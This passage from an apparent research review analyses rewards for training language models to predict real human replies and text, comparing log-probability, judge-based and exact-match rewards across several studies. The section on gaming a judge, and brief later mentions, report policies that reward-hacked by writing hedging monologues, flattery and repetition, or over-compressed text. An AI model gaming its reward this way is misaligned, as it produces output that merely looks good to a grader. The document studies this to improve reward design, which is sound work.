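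The paper also gives examples of what thinking added under the log-probability reward. In one conversation, a sick child talks to their mother, who in the real dialogue replied that she had better take the child to the doctor. The SFT model had the mother say, "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The model trained with thoughts wrote, "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today." The second reply shows a better grasp of what a mother would do, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the two models differ in this way.

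### Gaming a judge that has the answer

The judge-trained policies learned to write very long replies, restate what the other speaker said, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Some replies included extra alternatives in brackets. In the published examples, the model without thinking produced a long monologue of tangential worries, and the one with thinking was excessively polite and kept affirming the speaker. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned other tricks.

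The completeness grade explains most of these tricks. The policy cannot see the real reply, so it has to guess what the person said. Suppose a friend who hears about the lost cat would do one of four equally likely things: express hope, ask about another pet, offer to search, or talk about a pet of their own. A reply that does only one has the right content a quarter of the time, but a reply that does all four always has it, and so gets full marks when the grade penalizes only missing information.

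The other grade should have penalized such a reply, since no friend would mean all four things at once, but the penalty was evidently too small. Neither grade could exceed 1, so a total of 1.8 requires each to average at least 0.8. The judge therefore rated these texts as close in meaning to short human replies, even though no annotator preferred them to those replies. Style was the criterion most likely to lower a monologue's score, and the researchers had dropped it along with one other.

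The policy had few other constraints. It could write up to 1,024 tokens where people had written a sentence or two. The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 according to the main text and 0.01 according to the list of settings. Even at 0.01, a habit that raised the judge's score by only 0.05 points could spread as far as the compliments in the earlier example.

This was an anchored reward, but it failed because the comparator barely penalized text that the real reply did not contain. The choice of comparator therefore matters as much as the choice of reference text, and good human dialogue cannot make up for a comparator that rewards the wrong similarities.

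### How much weight the numbers can bear

The human comparison cannot show which of the two best models, with win rates of 47.25% and 49.75%, is better. Two annotators each judged 100 items, making 200 judgments per model, so these rates are possible only if a tie counts as half a win. The 2.5-point gap is equivalent to five judgments. Even if all 200 judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 10 percentage points. Detecting a true 2.5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 6,300 judgments per model.

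The improvements over the original model, of about 11 and 13 points, are only just larger than that margin, and the two annotators' judgments aren't fully independent evidence because they judged the same items. The evidence that the judge-trained models failed is stronger. If their true win rate were 3%, they would win none of 100 comparisons only about one time in twenty. But the result doesn't measure how bad their replies were in other respects, because a monologue is obvious beside a one-line answer and annotators could have rejected it for its length alone.

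The log-probabilities are less informative than the large differences suggest. SFT and log-probability training with thoughts both optimize this number, so they have an advantage on it. Reinforcement learning can also lower it without making replies worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained with RLHF with their base models on nine collections of text. The RLHF models gave lower probabilities to what people had written, even in chat data, and further training on the same collections did not remove the gap. Yet the RLHF models are much better at answering at length.

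Li and colleagues found that RLHF models concentrate their probability on a few ways of answering, so that separate answers to the same question share long passages word for word. Suppose people answer a question in ten ways, all equally good and equally common. A model that uses each of them 10% of the time gives every real answer a log-probability of −2.30. A model that uses one of them 91% of the time and the others 1% each gives the real answers an average log-probability of −4.15, although its answers are no worse. The judge-trained model without thinking fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and a fall like that could happen this way with no loss of quality. The human comparison rules out that explanation here, and it deserves more weight than the log-probabilities.

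### Stronger judges

The judge and the policy started as the same model. Gandhi and colleagues report that all the hacks they saw worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. A stronger judge would therefore have resisted these particular replies better, but training against Claude might still have gone badly, because it would have rewarded replies that exploit Claude's weaknesses instead of Qwen's.

Two later studies trained against better judges. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using GPT-5-mini as a judge, which compared the policy's replies with what real people had written in news comments, book reviews, emails and other settings. A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then graded how well the replies captured the real ones. The judge-trained policy with thinking averaged 10.4%, against 8.4% for the same model before training and 6.5% for SFT,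 so the gains from training against one judge also appeared in another judge's scores.

Human raters did not favor the judge-trained policy over the untrained model. Wu and colleagues asked 111 participants to write their own reply to a Reddit post and then rate three models' replies for similarity to it. The judge-trained policy came first for 27.9% of participants and the untrained model for 30.6%, a difference of three people. The third model came first for 41.4%. It had also learned from GPT-5-mini's comparisons with real replies, but during training it wrote out the person's likely stance, emotions, values and so on, and the judge graded these separately. Wu and colleagues argue that a single grade for a whole reply doesn't identify which part the policy got wrong.

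Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did more to protect the comparator. Their judge, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, identifies one to three key points in the real reply, grades how well the policy's reply covers them, and subtracts a penalty for unsupported or irrelevant additions. A reply scores zero if it copies the conversation or sounds like an assistant answering a question. A separate penalty applies to replies much shorter or longer than the real one, with a penalty-free range of 0.6 to 1.4 times its length in the chat data. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, also began from SFT on real replies, so it had already learned roughly how people write.

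Human raters saw each user's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that user had written. With 600 judgments per model and dataset, they chose the reply from the policy trained for similarity 50% of the time on chat conversations and 52% on Reddit, compared with 49% and 41% for SFT alone. The 95% margins of error were between 4.5 and 6 points. Training with a judge that sees the real reply can therefore avoid degrading the replies and, on Reddit, improve them. Wang and colleagues' experiment differed from the smaller one in its policy, starting point, judge, judge instructions and treatment of length, so their results can't show which difference prevented the collapse seen in the smaller experiment.

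For their preferred reward, the judge reads the real reply and the policy's reply in random order and rates from 1 to 7 which one the real user wrote, with higher ratings favoring the policy's. People chose the trained policy's reply over the real one in 57% of comparisons on chat and 50% on Reddit. In preliminary runs, the policy had learned to write replies that the judge considered clearly more human than the real ones, so Wang and colleagues gave no extra reward for ratings above 5. The 57% is still a little odd, because a perfect imitation of the user would win half the time. The policy may be exaggerating the traits that people expect of the user.

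Researchers also disagree about whether an LLM judge can do this task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompted judges are poor at telling real users' text from AI text, and notes that the best commercial detectors are models trained for the purpose. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the human raters in most conditions, though many of the raters' win rates were close to chance.

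### Imitation as a second difference

In the original experiment, the judge-trained models received only grades, whereas both successful models trained directly on the wording of human replies. Some of the advantage that Gandhi and colleagues attribute to the log-probability reward may therefore come from imitation, which teaches a model to write short, casual turns regardless of how its thoughts are rewarded. SFT alone accounted for nearly 11 of the 13 points by which the best model beat the original model.

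Wang and colleagues provide a partial test, because their version of the log-probability reward omitted the imitation step, which had made training less stable in their set-up. Their model started from SFT but then learned only from the reward for its thoughts. An LLM judge rated its replies below those of both judge-trained policies, and in the published Reddit examples it was wordy where the real user had written a single sharp line. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their human comparison because of the judge's ratings.

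## Rewarding the probability of the real continuation

In the dialogue experiment, the judge-trained policies raised their scores by changing the replies that the judge graded. Under the log-probability reward, the policy's thoughts help a scorer predict what the person really said. A short proof shows that accurate predictions earn the highest average reward.

### Why accurate forecasts earn the most

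Let $p(y)$ be how often people say $y$ at a given point in a conversation, and $q(y)$ the probability that the scorer gives it. The real continuation comes from $p$, so the average reward is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{-H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable people are at this point, and no policy can change it. The other term is never positive. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$, so this term is at most $\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right)$. That sum cannot exceed zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The average reward is therefore highest only when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

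Suppose that at some point in a conversation, people say yes 60% of the time and no 40%. The table compares the log score with a reward equal to the probability the model assigns to the real answer.

| Forecast (yes / no) | Average log-probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 40% | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 90% / 10% | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% / 0% | −∞ | 0.60 |

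When the reward is the plain probability, the honest forecast earns 0.52 on average, and putting all the probability on yes earns 0.60. The average reward, $\sum_y p(y)q(y)$, is linear in the forecast, so it is highest when all the probability goes to the most likely text. This does little harm in arithmetic, where there is one right answer, but a conversational model trained this way would learn to give the most common reply every time.

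The proof also covers thoughts if the policy writes them without access to the continuation. After a thought $z$, the average reward is $-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z))$. A long or flattering thought can raise this only by bringing the scorer's forecast closer to what people say. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for single tokens, that the average gain from a thought equals the amount by which it lowers the forecast's cross-entropy, $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The result requires the exact logarithm, so clipping low scores weakens it.

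Wang and colleagues object that rewards of this kind credit only one of many plausible replies. This does make the reward noisy on any single example. But across many similar conversations, a forecast earns the highest average reward when the probability it gives each plausible reply matches how often that reply occurs, so the reward doesn't push the model towards one "correct" reply. The model does need enough similar conversations to learn these probabilities.

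The logarithm also changes how much a model learns from text it considers unlikely. The gradient of $\log q$ is $\frac{1}{q}\nabla q$, so at a probability of 0.01 it is 100 times as large as the gradient of $q$. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for tasks with right and wrong answers. They expand the logarithm of the success rate $s$ as

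$$\log s = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-s)^k}{k}$$

and show that ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term. Their test was an image classification task in which they could also train on the exact log-likelihood. Ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress from its low initial success rate, even with 1,024 guesses per image, while log-likelihood training improved steadily.

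Long texts have extremely low probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a log-probability of −1.2, the whole answer has a probability of $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. A thought that makes this answer a thousand times as probable adds 6.9 to a reward based on log-probability, but almost nothing to one based on the probability itself.

### How a model learns useful thoughts

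In most of these methods the policy is its own scorer. The probability it gives to a continuation $y$ in a context $x$ is an average over all the thoughts it might write, $\mathbb{E}_z[q(y\mid x,z)]$. The natural aim is to raise the logarithm of this average, but a few sampled thoughts give a biased estimate of its gradient. Gandhi and colleagues therefore optimize a lower bound:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[q(y\mid x,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

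This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm curves downwards. Suppose the policy writes two thoughts equally often, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.61. Training that raises the average of the logarithms raises a guaranteed minimum for the logarithm of the average.

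*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound and gives the size of the gap, which is the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over thoughts and that same distribution conditioned on the right answer. The gap is zero only if every thought makes the answer equally probable.

Writing out the average as $\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\log q(y\mid x,z)$, where $\pi(z\mid x)$ is the probability of writing thought $z$, shows how training can raise it. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

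$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla\log q(y\mid x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log q(y\mid x,z)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]$$

The left term is SFT with a thought inserted before the reply. It trains the model to better predict the real reply given that thought. The right term is reinforcement learning, which makes helpful thoughts more frequent. The baseline $b$ is typically the group's average score. In the example it is −1.61, so the better thought gets a weight of +0.69 and the worse one −0.69. If the model writes no thoughts, only the SFT term remains.

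The SFT term doesn't always help. On mathematics problems with short answers, Tang and colleagues got better results when they gave it a weight of 0.01 or less. They suspect that a higher weight teaches the model to recite the right answer even after a poor thought. On long proofs they needed a weight of about 1, and removing the term made their 70-billion-parameter model's predictions clearly worse. Wang and colleagues' log-probability version lacked this term, which may be one reason it did poorly.

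### Other ways to turn the probability into a reward

Several groups have proposed variants. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares most of them. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the real continuation, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the continuation before that token.

| Reward | Formula | Method that uses it |
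|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\log q(y\mid x,z)$ | – |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\log q(y\mid x,z)$ | – |
| Probability | $q(y\mid x,z)$ | VeriFree |
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t q(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$ | RLPR |
| Group log-probability | $\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_i q(y\mid x,z_i)$ | JEPO |

VeriFree's reward is the chance that an answer sampled after the thought would match the reference exactly. Computing this chance directly gives the same average reward as sampling an answer and checking it, with less noise and without generating the answer.

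RLPR averages the token probabilities, which stops the reward from vanishing on long texts. But the average penalises a badly predicted token only lightly. If the two tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their average is 0.455, slightly higher than the 0.45 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The log score strongly favours the second pair, whose log-probabilities sum to −1.61, compared with −4.71 for the first.

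Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe another method, NOVER, as using a geometric mean of per-token perplexities, where perplexity is the inverse of probability. This mean ranks the thoughts for a given continuation in the same order as the average log-probability. Dividing by length doesn't change which thought scores best either, because all the thoughts in a group share one continuation. It only reduces the weight of long continuations relative to short ones, and GRPO removes this effect by dividing by the standard deviation within each group.

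Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, tightens the lower bound by averaging the continuation's probability over several thoughts before taking the logarithm. With the two thoughts from the earlier example, the bound is −1.61 for single thoughts and −1.50 for groups of two, and larger groups bring it closer to the true value of −1.39.

JEPO also penalises a wrong guess less than the single-thought bound does. Suppose the real reply has a probability of 0.1 after each of three thoughts and 0.0001 after a fourth. Under the single-thought bound, the fourth thought scores −6.9 relative to the average of the other three. JEPO instead scores it by the difference between the group's result with and without that thought, which is only −0.29. The policy can therefore commit to a different guess in each thought, whereas the single-thought bound favours thoughts that hedge.

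On the MATH collection of competition problems, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO matched ordinary reinforcement learning on test problems without the automatic answer checker that the other method used for its reward. The single-thought version did worse. On a harder collection, where the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers, combining the two methods seemed to work best. The combination switched to JEPO whenever the checker rejected every sampled answer.

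### Rewarding only the improvement

A log-probability says little on its own about whether a thought helped, because some continuations are easy to predict anyway. Likelihood lift measures the difference the thought makes. In RLP, a method for training on ordinary documents, the reward for a thought $z$ written before token $y_t$ is

$$r(z) = \log q(y_t\mid y_{<t},z) - \log \bar q(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

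where $\bar q$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues make this copy lag behind the model partly to reduce reward hacking. But every thought before the same token has the same baseline, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. In their published algorithm, the baseline makes the reward easier to interpret without affecting the updates.

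The results suggest that training a model to produce thoughts that help it predict text can improve its reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks before this training and 36.0% after it, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same documents. After further standard training, the model trained with this method scored 42.5% and the ordinarily trained model scored 39.9%. The method uses much more computation per token, with 170 million tokens requiring as much as 6 billion tokens of ordinary training. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues matched the computation, the model trained with this method still scored higher, at 43.4% compared with 38.0%.

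A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 61.3%. Some of this gain may come from answering in the expected format, because the model's scores rose steeply on multiple-choice science questions but fell on one set of competition problems. After both models received the same further training, it led the comparison model by 2.8 points.

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) applied lift to much longer texts. They used 30 recent novels, with 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter.

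A fixed copy of the same model computed the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. Gurung and Lapata call the method VR-CLI and measure a plan's value by the percentage reduction in perplexity per token:

$$I = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right)$$

A plan received a reward of 0 if $I$ was below 0.05%, 0.5 if it was from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. These steps are less exact than the log score but make training steadier. They also give an empty plan no reward.

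An improvement of 2% adds about 0.02 to the log-probability of each token, which makes the real text of a 2,000-token chapter about $10^{17}$ times as probable. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter slightly less predictable. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.6% for historical novels to 1.7% for science fiction.

A plan that raises the probability of the real chapter may not lead to better writing, so Gurung and Lapata had the fixed model write chapters from the plans and asked people who worked in creative writing to compare them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which these readers preferred the chapter written from a trained model's plan.

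| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Plan from the untrained model | 64.7 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on real chapters | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 84.2 | 88.9 |

Each comparison rests on only 20 judgments. The overall preference over untrained plans is consistent with 11 wins out of 17, excluding ties, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The evidence that training improved the plans is therefore weaker than the evidence that a trained plan is better than none. Plans also helped creativity and language more than plot, which is strange.

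Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with readers' preferences (0.33). This supports the reward as a rough guide to quality, but many plans that predicted the real chapter better did not lead to chapters that readers preferred. In initial tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any model-written one. The SFT model's poor results are weak evidence about SFT in general, since it had only about a thousand chapters to learn from and often repeated itself.

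### The rewards compared on short and long answers

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these rewards. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. They used about 7,000 problems from MATH and 39,000 from DeepScaleR, all mathematics problems with short answers. They also used about 50,000 examples each from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with mostly long responses, and NuminaProof, a collection of mathematical proofs.

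Besides the likelihood rewards, the researchers tested SFT without thoughts and, for the short answers, ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They sampled 32 thoughts per problem for most of the short-answer runs and four for the long answers. The table shows the results for Qwen on MATH and NuminaProof. "Greedy" means that the model always chose the most likely next token of its answer, and "sampled" means that it drew tokens at random according to its probabilities.

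| Training | MATH, correct (greedy) | MATH, correct (sampled) | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, log-probability per token | Proofs, tokens of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | −1.184 | 225.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | – | – |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | −1.017 | 5.3 |
| Average log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 | −1.024 | 9.0 |
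| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | −1.186 | 225.2 |
| Average probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | −1.022 | 10.0 |
| SFT, no thoughts | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | −1.017 | 5.0 |

With greedy decoding, models trained on any of the likelihood rewards solved problems about as well as models trained by checking their answers. When answers were sampled instead, log-probability training gave scores 7 to 13 points lower across the two models and two mathematics datasets.

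The 60/40 example shows why. A model that samples from an honest forecast matches the real answer 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the likelier answer matches it 60% of the time. Log-probability training preserves honest uncertainty, which lowers accuracy when there is one right answer but is useful in conversation, where people say different things. JEPO recovered part of the lost accuracy. With four thoughts per problem, its sampled answers were correct about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than those from plain log-probability training.

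On proofs, the plain probability reward barely changed either model, as expected with probabilities this small. The researchers subtracted a group average from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which would have magnified the tiny differences. On Alpaca, the same reward slightly improved Qwen's log-probability and made Llama's worse. Log-probability training matched SFT on both long datasets.

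Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment shows that plain probability clearly fails on long answers, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion that log-probability is the only reward that works in every setting. Average log-probability and average probability come within about 0.015 of the log-probability reward on all the long-answer tests, and average probability does better than log-probability with sampled answers on MATH. The case for log-probability over these two depends more on the proof than on this experiment.

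### Thoughts that shrink to nothing

As the last column of the table shows, log-probability training matched SFT on proofs because the models had learned to stop thinking, which turned the method into SFT. Qwen's thoughts on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to 5.3, close to the 5 recorded for SFT, which are only formatting. Llama's shrank from 474 tokens to 9. On Alpaca, thoughts ended at about 14 tokens for Llama and 17 for Qwen.

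The probabilities confirm this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also scored each proof by averaging its probability over 32 thoughts, which should raise the log-probability if some thoughts help more than others. For Qwen it stayed at −1.0174. Every thought made the proof equally probable, as happens when thoughts are empty, and this closed the gap in the lower bound. On MATH, where the model kept its thoughts, averaging raised the log-probability from −0.44 to −0.39.

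The thoughts probably shrink because, before training, the models predict a reference answer better right after the question than after a thought of their own. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems, longer thoughts about the same problem tended to go with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer. Training compares thoughts only within a problem, so it favours the short ones. On the mathematics problems with short answers, the thoughts also shrank at first but then grew back. Qwen's averaged 222 tokens before training on MATH and 381 at the end.

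The researchers tried to preserve the thoughts on long answers with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for thoughts below a minimum length. Both preserved the thoughts, but the predictions got worse. In another attempt, they first trained the Llama model to predict proofs that followed its own thoughts, so that a thought would no longer interfere with the prediction. Its thoughts then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its predictions still only matched SFT.

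Tang and colleagues did better on a similar collection of proofs. Their models gave the real proofs a higher probability after JEPO than after SFT, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Models may therefore be able to learn useful thoughts about long texts, but doing so may take a lot of training. Neither study checked whether its models could write correct proofs.

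### Why thinking helped in the dialogue experiment

In the dialogue experiment, thinking raised the log-probability of real replies well above SFT, by 0.48 per token. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that stopped thinking about proofs, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between the dialogue and proof results.

The length of the target text is a more likely reason. A thought may identify what someone is about to say, but this information raises the log-probability of the whole text by only a limited amount. Suppose it adds 6, which is 0.4 per token for a 15-token reply and 0.01 per token for a 600-token proof. If the presence of a thought also lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.02, this subtracts 0.3 from the reply's total and 12 from the proof's. Overall, the thought then makes the reply more probable but the proof less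 probable.

The early part of a long text also shows where the rest is going. The model predicts each token after reading the real tokens before it, so once the opening lines of a proof show the method, a thought that guessed the method does little to improve its predictions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may have time to reason internally while it processes a long answer.

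The other results mostly fit this account. On the short mathematics answers, thinking beat SFT by about 0.17 to 0.25 per token, while the best chapter plans, those for science fiction, added only about 0.017 per token to real chapters. The attempt to get Llama used to its own thoughts reduced the harm they did but still brought no gain over SFT, which suggests that this harm is only part of the explanation.

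Differences in training could also explain some of the contrast. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 thoughts per example, while the other study sampled four for its long answers. Sampling more thoughts gives a clearer signal about which ones help. Gandhi and colleagues also trained their thinking model to predict each real reply after many different thoughts, so it may have had more training on the replies than the SFT model.

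Replacing each of the trained dialogue model's thoughts with one from an unrelated conversation would help distinguish between these explanations. If the thoughts contain useful information about the reply, the reply's log-probability should fall sharply. Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose testing datasets with answers that range from short to long, to find the length at which thinking stops being useful.

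## Rewarding a generated continuation that matches the real one

The log-probability reward evaluates a prediction of the real reply, not the reply the policy would write. A more direct method is to have the policy write a continuation and use a comparator to check it against the hidden real one. The result then depends on which differences the comparator ignores.

Suppose someone asks at seven on a Saturday evening whether the pharmacy is still open, and the real answer is "No, it closes at six on Saturdays." The table shows the scores four comparators would give three other replies. The checklist is a deliberately loose LLM judge that checks only whether a reply answers the question, gives a closing time and mentions the day.

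| Reply | Exact match | Exact match with the opening | Same meaning as the opening | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| "It shuts at six on Saturdays, so no." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| "Yes, it's open until eight on Saturdays." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The paraphrase is as good as the real answer, but it scores zero under both kinds of exact match. The reply that begins with "Yes" would send someone to a closed pharmacy, yet it gets full marks on the checklist. The bare "No" scores well under the two rules that check only the opening, because those rules let the policy choose how much to predict.

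A comparator that is too strict wastes training samples. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so a group of eight replies that all score zero provides no training signal. This happens to 92% of groups when 1% of replies pass, and to 17% when 20% pass. A looser comparator provides more signal but sometimes reinforces the wrong text.

Like the plain probability reward, exact match also favours the most common reply, even when people say many different things.

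### Predicting the next token exactly

The rule that compares openings exactly comes from *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In this method, called RPT, the policy reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y_{[1:l]} \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

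where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $l$ its length in bytes (the units in which computers store characters), and $y_{[1:l]}$ the first $l$ bytes of the real continuation. The set $\mathcal{L}$ contains the lengths at which a token of the real text ends. If that text continues with the token "size", the guess "si" earns nothing. A correct prediction of several tokens earns the same 1 as a correct prediction of one, and it is never more likely to be right, so the policy has no reason to predict more than a single token.

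Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Many tokens in such text are easy to guess, so they used a smaller model to filter out positions where the next token was nearly certain. They used no KL penalty and argue that a fixed rule inherently minimizes reward hacking. The argument is convincing for this reward, because a long or flattering thought gets no reward unless the predicted bytes match the real text, which the model cannot change.

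Without thinking, the original model correctly predicted 41.6% of tokens in held-out solutions at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 20.4% at the hardest. After RPT, the model reached 45.1% and 23.8% with thinking. The original model scored only 3.3% and 1.4% when it had to think first. Scores that low suggest it was failing at the unfamiliar task format, so its scores without thinking are the more useful baseline.

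The training also raised scores on two sets of general questions, from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro. The paper claims a lead of about 22 points over a 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, but its table shows a lead of 14.6. The larger model also answered without thinking first.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, whose RLP method uses likelihood lift, object that RPT's reward is sparse and depends on a second model to choose the tokens. For conversation, a more serious problem is that a single token often reflects wording more than meaning. In the pharmacy example, "No" happens to contain the answer. If the person had said "It shuts at six", the same rule would have rewarded "It" and rejected "No".

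### Matching the meaning of the next sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, replaced the exact rule with an LLM judge. In their method, RLPT, the policy reasons about a passage and then writes the next sentence. The researchers obtained 9 million sentences of 16 to 256 tokens, each with the text before it, from a billion tokens of web text. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the prediction and the real text and gives a 1 or a 0.

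Originally, a prediction had to mean the same as the real next sentence. This was too strict, because a reasonable prediction often contains a little more or less than that sentence. The judge now sees several of the sentences that follow and checks whether the prediction means the same as the beginning of that passage. Its instructions allow different wording, but the prediction must keep every specific detail and may not summarize. With this rule, all eight predictions in a group failed less often, and the trained model did better on benchmarks.

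One published example uses a puzzle about the total number of legs on a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (small relatives of spiders). The partial solution shows that the total leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. In the real next sentence, 82 is the only one of the five proposed totals with that remainder, so Edith is right. The policy checked all five numbers and made the same point in a sentence that began "Only Edith's answer", which an exact comparison would reject at the first word.

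The table gives average scores on eight knowledge, science and mathematics benchmarks. All the models began with SFT on 100,000 instruction-following examples.

| Model | After SFT | After further next-token training | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.0 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |

The paper's main claim is that RLPT gave the 8-billion-parameter model a gain of about 4.6 points over further next-token training, which made every model worse. RLPT improved on the models' starting scores by 2.5 to 2.8 points. A gain of 2.2 to 2.4 points remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

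These gains require a lot of computation. For the smallest model, a full pass over the data would take 26,126 GPU hours with RLPT, compared with 51 for next-token training. The actual runs covered 6% of the data but still used about 30 times as many GPU hours as a full pass of next-token training. With equal computation, RLPT performed better, but mainly because next-token training was degrading the model's existing knowledge.

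Li, Li and colleagues also compared their method, RLPT, with RPT and RLP on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. RLPT averaged 42.6, RPT 39.0 and RLP 37.6. RPT therefore scored above RLP, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found RLP better. The new comparison does not settle the disagreement, because the RPT run started from the SFT model and lowered its score from 40.0 to 39.0, while the RLP results came from the training done for the original RLP paper.

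Small judges worked almost as well as a large one. After 128 training steps, the smallest model averaged 41.7 with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and 41.1 and 41.5 with two judges of under 2 billion parameters. In the dialogue experiment, a small judge with access to the real reply had rewarded long monologues, so this result is encouraging. The judge's instructions probably matter here, because a monologue that covers every possibility does not have the same meaning as the opening of the real text and so should score 0.

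A checklist can instead reward text that is too short. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) trained a model to write scientific abstracts that fit a list of details, such as the organism and the research goal. The model learned to put all the details into one very short sentence, and a judge that checked each detail separately gave that sentence 8 out of 8.

The rule in RLPT still lets the policy predict less, as the bare "No" did. Li, Li and colleagues list reward hacking as a possible limitation. They measured success on benchmarks with right answers, so their results do not show whether the model's sentences became better or just safer to predict.

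### Credit for answers that are nearly right

Both RPT and RLPT give a reward of 0 or 1. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, gives partial credit without a separate judge. It takes an answer $a$ that the policy wrote and a reference answer $a^*$, and estimates how probable the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to $a$:

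$$\rho(a,a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j} q(a\mid x,z_j)\, q(a^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j} q(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are thoughts sampled from the policy, 16 per question in the experiments. The formula averages the reference answer's probability over these thoughts, giving the most weight to those most likely to produce $a$.

One training question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, earned a reward of 0.752, while the wrong answers 13 and 94 earned 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its being close to 14. More precisely, the reward depends on whether similar reasoning leads to both answers.

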